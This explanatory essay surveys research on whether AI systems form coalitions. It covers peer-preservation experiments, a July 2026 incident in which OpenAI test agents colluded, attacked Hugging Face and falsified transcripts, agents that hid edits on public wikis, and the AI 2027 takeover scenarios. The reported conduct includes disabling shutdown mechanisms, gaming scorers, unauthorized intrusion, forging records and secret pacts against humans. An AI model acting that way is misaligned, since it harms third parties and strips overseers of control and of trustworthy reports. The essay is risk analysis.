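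All eight models sometimes protected their peers by inflating scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms, or copying the other model to a different server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task and argued that the shutdown was unethical. Models also protected peers with a bad history, though less often. Some models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had information about a peer, and in 1% when it didn't.

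Song told Kahn that the team doesn't know why this happens. The models might be playing a role, imitating human loyalty in their training data, or overgeneralizing a rule against causing harm. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers also mention "something resembling AI solidarity". Of these explanations, solidarity would matter most to the argument about coalitions, because AIs that cared about one another would have less need to check and enforce their agreements.

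Later tests count against that explanation. Other researchers repeated the experiments on five of the models and again found that they protected peers, especially trusted ones, although some rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. They then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected people and AIs about equally, which looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than loyalty to AIs.

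Even so, a model that covers for any other model would be a poor informer. People who want AIs to report one another's plots need them to do so even when a report will get a trusted partner shut down. They would also need to keep the threat of shutdown from discouraging honest reports, perhaps by promising to store the accused model instead of deleting it.

There is less evidence on whether models prefer AIs to people when choosing partners. Lee cites a 2025 study by Papachristou and Yuan in which language models forming a network preferred to link to models like themselves. Kundu and colleagues also found that most models cooperated more when they believed their opponent was similar to them. Both results concern similarity between models and don't compare AI partners with human ones.

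### Sorting the results

The experiments differ in whether the researchers asked for collusion, whether the agents wanted different things, and who paid for the result.

| Experiment | Instructed to collude? | Conflicting goals? | Who lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market division (Lin and colleagues; Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | No, only to maximize profit | Yes, each sought its own profit | Buyers |
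| Pricing (Lee; Keppo and colleagues; Bichler and colleagues) | No, only to maximize profit | Yes, each sought its own profit | Buyers |
| Vending businesses (Andon Labs) | No, only to make money | Yes, each sought its own balance | Customers, and partners in broken deals |
| Secret coalition (Nakamura and colleagues) | Yes | Only between the coalition and its teammates | Teammates, and sometimes the whole team |
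| Private channel alone (Nakamura and colleagues) | No | No | No reliable loss |
| Spread of cheating (Vaid) | No, the rules forbade cheating, but Vaid planted most first cheats | No | People who wanted correct code |
| Protecting a peer (*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*) | No | No | The company that gave the task |

The market experiments are the best evidence that AIs with conflicting goals can share gains at someone else's expense without being told to. But in a real market the extra profit would go to the companies using the agents, so the agents were serving the people they worked for, even if those people might not have approved of the method. The agents that cheated on tests or protected a peer did act against the people who gave them their tasks, but their goals didn't conflict with each other. In none of these experiments did agents with different goals make a deal against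 the people they worked for.

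## What did AI agents do together in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They spent days working together to find ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, mostly hoping to find clues there.

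*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents cooperated. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they examined a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say they flagged every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

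The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the analysis. The investigators caught several of its mistakes and expect that they missed others. They couldn't rule out that the model had misled them, and they worry that it made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. Many of their counts are therefore rough.

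### How the agents found each other

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program using one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so most of the agents that looked for help there were probably stuck.

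OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. On July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all used, and it left a request for help where they might see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its private reasoning. By the end of July 13, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

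Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without completing the task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But some had read the paper that describes the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the proof and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the nonexistent scorer because the mistake spread on the board as easily as their discoveries did.

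The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, because agents hoped private data there would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 11, one agent found a way in, another confirmed that it worked, and hundreds stopped their other work to join. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

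### Who did what

About ten hours after the first request for help, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. This newcomer became the most important coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work they could trace back to the newcomer.

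The coordinator had no obvious way to make other agents obey. Agents took its assignments because they wanted the results, or because they treated a confident message as an instruction. Many joined a project without being asked. During the attack, they specialized in different "lanes", with some looking for login details and others exploring Hugging Face's systems. Agents other than the coordinator organized most of that work. The coordinator sent a few assignments and seemed to lose interest when the attack didn't help with its own plans.

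Most of the traffic looked more like an online forum than a chain of command. Besides files, agents sent about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and about 19,000 that asked for something. Fewer than 4,000 claimed a job, proposed a plan, or told others to wait or go ahead.

Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't see how the scorer handles it. In a group, one agent could submit while others waited for information to come back. But the agents had found no general way to deceive the scorer by July 13, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

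### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents invented rules to avoid ruining one another's work when they shared files. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared resource, post a HOLD to make others wait, or VETO a proposal.

Sometimes the rules worked well. In one team, a shared file vanished while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate remembered that another agent had once waited a while before stepping in, so it tested its copy, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back, thanked it, and held off making changes of its own.

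At other times, the rules had little effect. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and took the silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its team's work despite a HOLD, and wondered whether whoever did it was reckless or malicious. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent ignored requests to pause while its messages blocked everyone else's. Wijk and colleagues describe no penalty for breaking the rules, so the rules restrained only the agents that were willing to follow them.

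The board also had no way to stop an agent from posting under another's name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally done this and set off an unintended action. Agents then started adding cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that a message came from the agent that had first claimed the name. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

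More than a thousand agents cooperated for over four days with no reliable way of knowing who was speaking. They could manage with little checking because nearly all of them wanted the same information, so an agent had little to gain by lying. Two AIs dividing the world would have more to gain by lying to each other, so they would need to check more carefully.

### Risking their own task

Some of the group's experiments were likely to end the run of whichever agent tried them. One early volunteer agreed to try something that might crash the computer it was running on. It said it would report the result, but it never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were telling everyone not to repeat the test. Later, the main coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers that had little budget left.

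One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it to honor its commitment because the information would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness favored going ahead. It probably took part, although the investigators did not confirm this.

These agents often had less to lose than they made it sound. Many had already cheated and seen the answer to their task, and believed the scorer would fail them for it whatever they did next. Other agents urged one such agent to sacrifice itself even though it had a very large budget left. It worried about giving up its chance, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

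An agent that still expected to pass could be more careful. The agent that first suggested sending back information about the scorer had prepared an ambitious version of the experiment for its own submission. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting because it decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the small benefit.

### Doubts and refusals

The agents generally knew that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. One acknowledged this but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it recognized it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as authorization. Vaid's agents had likewise become much more willing to cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it.

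A few agents refused to take part. One saw what others were doing on Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. More often, an agent ruled out some actions but continued with others. One used stolen login details but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought the ethical risk was too great.

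The agents could also hold one another to such limits. One asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Judging by its name, the agent that objected was the one that had found the way into Hugging Face.

No agent warned a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of those agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead. Even the agents that objected did not report the others, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AIs will inform on one another. But nobody had offered them a reward for reporting, and it is unclear what they would have done if reporting had been easy and had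 helped them pass.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. About 7% of the transcripts contain small tests in which they succeeded. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found little reasoning about deceiving people. But the methods also affected the transcripts the investigators were reading, and more extensive forgeries would have been harder to find.

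### Where the habit of cooperating came from

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, using an official tool for delegating tasks and exchanging information. It had not given these agents that tool, but the research model behind most of the incident had learned during training that it could sometimes find other agents without it. In May 2026, for instance, an agent in training left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Agents that found such notes sometimes realized they could use the same place to talk, and training then reinforced the behavior.

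OpenAI later examined one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began as an extension of what the models had learned from official teamwork. The agents may therefore have cooperated out of habit, without first working out that it would benefit them.

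Further training may be able to remove a habit that came from training. OpenAI says it is now teaching its models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. But developers still want agents that work well in teams, so they will have to discourage some cooperation while rewarding the rest.

The agents were also running without many of the safeguards that OpenAI includes in its customers' systems. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore better evidence of what such models can do than of how often a released product would do it.

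### The messages on public wikis

On September 4, 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, about a separate set of messages. Agents working on timed web-research tasks had left answers for one another on wikis that anyone could edit (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). They made about 13,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German programming wiki in one week in June. When they noticed a moderator deleting their pages, they made backup copies that the moderator would reach last. Fortune (2026) puts the total at more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 different names. Another Fortune article (2026) reports that researchers think this was a different group from the one that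 attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but nobody has independently confirmed much of it, and by September 10 OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The public posts reveal less about the agents' motives than the Hugging Face transcripts do, but they make it harder to blame the Hugging Face agents' cooperation entirely on impossible hacking tasks.

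### Organizing is not the same as bargaining

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that today's agents can organize on a large scale without human help. It is much weaker evidence that rival AIs could agree to divide anything. About 95% of the agents were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models came from the same developer. Each agent was trying to pass its own test, and one agent's success took nothing away from another's.

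The agents were also sharing methods of cheating, which, unlike steel, an agent can give away and still use. So they had no need to haggle over shares, and they could gain little by betraying one another. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, such as an offer to run a process for another agent if it would do the same in return, but these made up a tiny part of the traffic.

People who have studied the incident disagree about why the agents were so helpful. Cotra was struck by how often the agents helped one another when it didn't particularly benefit their own tasks. The investigators looked for free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own problem while pushing others to do the shared work, and didn't notice any. Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover that starts inside an AI company.

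In the blog essay *Help peer*, Goedecke bases a different conclusion on one agent's private reasoning. The agent considered helping a peer and noted that this wouldn't benefit its own task. It then reasoned that if another agent had more free time, the group might find a method that worked for everyone. Goedecke takes this as a sign that models cooperate when they expect to benefit, and don't treat other copies' tasks as their own. On this view, a world with many AI agents would have the same failures of cooperation as a world of people.

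One line of reasoning can't settle this, but the investigators also examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI analyst classified the motives and could assign several to the same agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
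| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Goedecke's explanation fits most of these agents, since nearly all of them wanted something that might help them pass. It doesn't fit the agents that arranged to send information to the others after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer benefit from anything the group learned. Some of them called this altruistic. So the agents sometimes helped with nothing to gain, though often when they gave up little by helping.

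Even if Goedecke's reading is right, AIs that cooperate only when it serves their goals could still form a coalition. The generosity that Cotra noticed would help them form one only if it extended to AIs with different goals, and nearly all of these agents were helping copies of themselves with the same goal.

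## What do written scenarios of a division between AIs show?

Detailed accounts of AIs with different goals dividing the world exist only in fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes two rival superintelligences negotiating a peace treaty that secretly serves their own interests. In a later story from the same group, three AIs bargain over Earth and space.

The first story starts in the present. Its writers repeatedly asked what would happen next and rewrote the whole story many times until they found it plausible. They say much of it is guesswork. In the later parts, they had to predict the strategy of AIs more capable than the best people, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

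Writing out every step of a scenario forces the author to decide who knows what and when, which can stay vague in a general argument. But a plausible scenario can still be unlikely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance.

### A treaty between two misaligned AIs

In the first story, an American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027, researchers warn that Agent-4, the AI that OpenBrain depends on for its research, may be misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it, and the story has an ending for each decision. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

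Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior American officials. In 2028, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, realizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it could. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other against people. Each convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries rush to build AI-run factories and weapons.

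In 2029, the AIs propose a way out of the arms race: they will together design a new AI, Consensus-1, to replace them both. Consensus-1 combines the goals of the two misaligned AIs, which made the deal to avoid fighting each other, but people believe its goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish.

| When | What the AIs do | What most people believe | Can people still object? |
|---|---|---|---|
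| December 2027 | Agent-5 gains influence over the US government | AI is making life better and America is winning the race | Yes, but this is probably their last real chance |
| 2028 | The two AIs make a secret pact and encourage an arms race | The other country is the threat | Officials can refuse the AIs' advice but almost never do |
| 2029 | Consensus-1 replaces both AIs | The treaty has brought peace | They would lose any fight |
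| Early 2030 | Consensus-1 expands its factories around human settlements | Developers have solved alignment | No, and few want to |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons | | No |

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how the two AIs divide what they gain. By 2035 in their story, data centers and laboratories arranged to suit Agent-4 cover the Earth, and robots are spreading through space. This world also accommodates the Chinese AI's goals, but the writers left out how because the details didn't seem important. The story therefore offers little insight into bargaining over shares, which could be one of the hardest parts of a real deal.

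People lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, before the AIs make their pact and well over a year before the treaty. At that point, people could probably still shut Agent-5 down if it attacked openly, but it never gives them an obvious reason to. People lose power because they come to depend on Agent-5, and the treaty later determines which AIs get that power.

The pact might still have made a difference, because only DeepCent-2 really understands what Agent-5 is doing. China's leader might have listened to a warning, since he had already offered major concessions for a pause after Chinese safety researchers scared him. Agent-5's deal with DeepCent-2 silences the most capable potential informer. Nobody in the story makes DeepCent-2 a better offer for its help.

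### Why neither AI cheats

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how the two AIs can replace themselves without trusting each other. Both countries gradually switch their computer chips to Consensus-1, which will defend the treaty against either side. If one side breaks the treaty when the switch is 30% complete, it has to fight 30% of its own machines as well as all of the other side's.

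Suppose each side has 100 equally powerful data centers. A side that cheats after switching 30 of them to Consensus-1 has 70 left against 130. It could hide a few more, but the machines already running Consensus-1 would help find them. Cheating therefore becomes less attractive as the switch goes on.

This works less well when one side is much stronger. Suppose one side has 500 data centers and the other has 100. When the switch is 30% complete, the stronger side still controls 350 and faces 250, so it could cheat and expect to win. It loses its majority only after switching more than 40% of its data centers. The weaker side would therefore want the stronger one to switch first.

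The method also depends on Consensus-1 following the treaty. The writers say that nobody could build such an AI today, but that anyone who had solved alignment for superintelligence could do it easily. An AI that can make a successor follow a company's rules can make one follow a treaty instead.

### When one of the AIs works for people

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and eventually builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its American overseers want. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits to being misaligned and offers to betray China.

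The American side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do almost anything it wants on Earth, and would accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in return for a few more percent of space. The AIs hide this deal behind a public peace treaty, and Consensus-1 enforces both. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the public treaty. In 2030, a coup that the AIs have planned for years brings down China's government.

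The writers considered whether the White House could warn China by making its case under an AI lie detector. They concluded that China wouldn't trust an American lie detector, and that DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one. People on the two sides can't make a separate deal because each side can check the other only by relying on an AI.

### Three AIs divide space

The later story, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts from different assumptions. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, each a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. Alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts more competently, and the AIs rely more on persuasion and manipulation.

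Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover its misalignment, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The Chinese AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and the two cooperate. They mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs into every part of DeepCent's work, so that neither could seize power alone. Deep-1 soon becomes a more capable system called Deep-2.

Meanwhile, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's AI, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly accuses Agent-4. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and accuses Elara-3 in return, so human experts can't be sure which is right. The government decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and shuts it down anyway. It can do without Agent-4 partly because it still has Elara-3. This is one way competition between companies helps people in the scenario.

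By then, Agent-4 has copied itself elsewhere. It publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of drones, missiles and some biological weapons. They estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world, mostly by turning countries against one another. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data center fails to start a wider war, they offer Elara-3 a deal.

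| AI | Whose goals it serves | Share of space | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | Its own | 50% | None |
| Agent-4 | Its own | 25% | None |
| Elara-3 | Those of the US and its allies | 25% | All of it |

The three AIs design their own Consensus-1 to enforce these shares, along with a public arms control treaty. Making enough special chips to run it takes nearly a year. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger AI. Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's AI chips by the end of 2028.

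Only the highest levels of the US government know about the division of space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments that use them only about the arms treaty. In the following decades, people keep the Earth and settle their part of space. However, the governments of China and other authoritarian countries fall and the US leads a new world government, so "people" are mainly represented by the US and its allies.

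### Why people get more in the later story

In the race ending, no one represents people at the negotiations, and the AIs have little to fear from humans. In the later story, Elara-3 bargains for people, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war. They also need a deal quickly, because America's greater computing power will soon make Elara-3 much stronger than they are.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 also care little about Earth, but that alone wouldn't have saved people. Agent-4 has much the same goals in the race ending, where Consensus-1 kills people because they are in the way of its factories. An AI may want Earth for its first factories even if it expects to find nearly all its resources in space.

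The outcome is better largely because the story assumes that alignment is slightly easier. The AI Futures Project changed several assumptions at once, so we can't tell from comparing the stories how much people gained from competition between American companies. Competition also pushes the companies in the story to release their AIs too early, and one of those AIs causes four deaths in a hospital.

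People still give up a lot for peace. If the misaligned AIs have a 10% chance of winning a war, people have about a 90% chance of keeping everything. In Fearon's model of war, it makes sense for people to settle for 25% of space only if the damage from fighting would be at least as bad for them as losing the other 65% they could expect to keep. A war with biological weapons might well be that bad. Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 get far more than their strength would suggest, because they are more willing than people to risk destruction.

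Forethought proposes training AIs to be averse to risk so that misaligned ones will settle for small rewards. In the later story, the aligned AI is the cautious one instead, and the misaligned AIs take advantage of it. A developer who made only its own well-behaved AI more cautious could weaken people's bargaining position.

### Could AIs build a joint successor?

Gatlen doubts that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could create Consensus-1 as the race ending describes, because their goals may be too entangled with the rest of their networks to pass on. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to transfer its goals with over 99% accuracy. In that time, people might become suspicious, or a newer AI might overtake both.

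The weaker AI, DeepCent-2, also has to check a design that comes partly from the much more capable Agent-5. DeepCent-2 might demand a larger share to make up for the risk of being tricked, and Agent-5 might refuse. For these reasons, Gatlen thinks the AIs might prefer a lottery to decide which one survives, since the winner could keep its own goals, though they would also need a way to enforce the lottery.

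The race ending partly addresses the problem of entangled goals. Before the deal, Agent-4 learns to understand its own network and rewrites much of it as readable code to create Agent-5. Agent-5 has one fairly simple goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Putting that goal into Consensus-1 might be much easier than transferring Agent-4's complicated mixture of drives. But the story doesn't explain how DeepCent-2 transfers its own goals.

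Gatlen also questions whether Agent-4 could have built Agent-5 so quickly, and gives Agent-4 a 7% chance of solving alignment well enough in a month. An AI that wasn't sure its successor would share its goals might secretly slow the work down. That would give people more time and delay the arrival of an AI able to negotiate the treaty.

The later story avoids some of these difficulties because Consensus-1 only enforces an agreement. It has to recognize which AI is entitled to which resources and stop the others from taking them, but it doesn't have to inherit anyone's complete goals. Its design would still be hard to check. Even after Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's AI chips, the three AIs are only fairly certain that it will honor the division of space.

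The AI Futures Project tried two other endings for the later story, one without Consensus-1 and one where Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems. The main writer was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending, but couldn't tell whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination. The idea of Consensus-1 came from *AI 2027*, so its appearance in both stories shouldn't count as two independent reasons to expect it.

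### How safe is the human share?

One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's website argued that people would no longer be in charge under Consensus-1, even if they seemed to be. Its decisions would be too many and too complicated for people to check, so people could only approve them. It might also conclude that human leaders threatened stability and start controlling what those leaders saw.

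People's 25% is therefore safe only as long as Consensus-1 keeps honoring it. People couldn't easily replace Consensus-1, because the new chips can't run anything else. Elara-3 would still be on their side, but if Consensus-1 is strong enough to restrain Agent-4 and Deep-2, it could probably restrain Elara-3 too. Years of good treatment wouldn't prove the share was secure. In the race ending, Consensus-1 gives people a comfortable life for months because waiting improves its chance of success.

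Consensus-1 might still keep the agreement. If Elara-3 helped design Consensus-1 well, it might protect people's share more reliably than any human institution could. But people would be relying on one AI's judgment of another, with no good way to correct a mistake.

Another reader questioned how the deal could happen. To be taken seriously, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 that they have dangerous weapons, but they also want to keep those weapons secret. Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. The reader also asked why other countries would sign the arms treaty, since they would wonder why the US was giving up its advantage. In the story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 advise many of these governments and can encourage them to sign. That may be enough, but the treaty then depends on the AIs already having a lot of political influence.

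### What the new forecasts change

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its writers thought events would probably move more slowly than in the story. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had about an 80% chance of going more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the story's measurable predictions for 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

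In November 2026, the group sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate from METR, which implies that AI already makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. By that estimate, AI reached this speedup about five months earlier than in the story.

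Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees about the dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also distinguishes the arrival of such an AI from a visible takeover, and both from the point at which people can no longer change the outcome. He thinks people could pass that point in 2027 but probably won't.

The new forecasts of AI capabilities make the stories more urgent, because AIs able to make such a deal could arrive before people have good ways to detect or prevent one. But the forecasts give no new reason to think that two AIs would be misaligned, could trust a joint successor, or would choose a treaty over a fight.

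Faster progress could make a treaty less likely. If AI improves very quickly, a two-month lead may leave the second AI too weak to bargain or to check the first one's designs. Theft could have the opposite effect by keeping the two sides closer in capability, and it might also make their AIs more alike. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the AI itself.

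AI Futures Project doesn't recommend either ending of its first story. Its *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen instead, and in it the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments reached an agreement before AIs were running the negotiations, they wouldn't have to rely on AIs to design the treaty that restrains those same AIs.

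## By what steps would people lose influence?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people lose their last real chance of control while AI is making their lives better. Their comfort is therefore a poor guide to their influence, which depends on how much the outcome would change if they wanted something different.

### Influence and luck

Suppose a town has to choose between a park and a swimming pool. Most residents want the park, and there is a 90% chance that the elected council will build it. If most residents had wanted the pool, the chance of a park would have been 10%. The difference, 80 percentage points, is one way to measure the residents' influence over the decision.

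Years later, an AI system runs the town. It favors parks because they need little maintenance, so the chance of a park is 99% if residents want one and 98% if they want a pool. Residents who like parks now get their way more often than before, but their influence has fallen from 80 percentage points to 1.

The philosopher Brian Barry would have called these residents lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) explains that Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, and luck as the chance of getting what you want without trying. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but no more powerful.

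Lukes and Haglund add that people can have power without using it deliberately. Business owners constrain politicians just by running their businesses, because a government's chances of re-election depend on the economy. Workers can have the same kind of power if a government drops a policy for fear of a strike that nobody has threatened. Comparing what happens under different wishes also detects this kind of influence, since people don't have to do anything for their wishes to matter.

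A full measure of people's influence would have to cover many possible wishes, since a town's residents might still be able to choose the color of the benches after losing influence over most other things. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For instance, if poorly coordinated AI systems threw the food supply into chaos, perhaps nobody would control it.

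People can also become richer while their influence over the world shrinks to almost nothing. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Total output | Output that people direct | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Later | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Much later | 100,000 | 400 | 0.4% |

In the last row, people have five times as much to spend as they do today, and they could all be healthy, safe and well entertained. But suppose they decide that half of the world's industry should be replaced with wilderness. They direct enough of the economy to do that today, but in the last row they could redirect only their own 400 units, and the other 99,600 would not change.

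Low influence may be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way of getting their influence back. People delegate decisions all the time while keeping the ability to change the instructions or replace whoever carries them out. A single figure for all of humanity also doesn't show how influence is divided among people, since the 80% in the first row could belong to billions of people or to ten.

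### Why companies and governments need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of drift in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think companies and governments serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Companies and governments also depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has never gone away. If AI systems did the work instead, the dependence would end, and deliberate steering would also become less effective because, for example, a strike does little harm to a company that doesn't need its workers.

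In the economy, a company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. AI systems can also work around the clock, and a company can copy a good one, which it can't do with a good employee. People who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which makes the takeover more likely. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay wouldn't prove that workers were safe.

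Work may start to move away from human values while people still do much of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents. If relying on an assistant leads a team to produce things its members wouldn't otherwise endorse, the team could still win because it is faster.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to disappear when their community fails, but AI systems could keep spreading it without them. Kulveit and colleagues give a mostly harmless early example of a cultural pattern reproduced with AI's help. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and other developers' models later took on the same character after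 a few lines of prompting.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes and soldiers and police officers to carry out orders, which they can refuse to do. AI systems could replace both kinds of support, and could help a government predict and stop protests. The nearest existing comparison is a state that lives on oil revenue and needs its citizens' taxes less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people. It goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries are more useful as examples of places where many citizens live well but have little say in who governs them.

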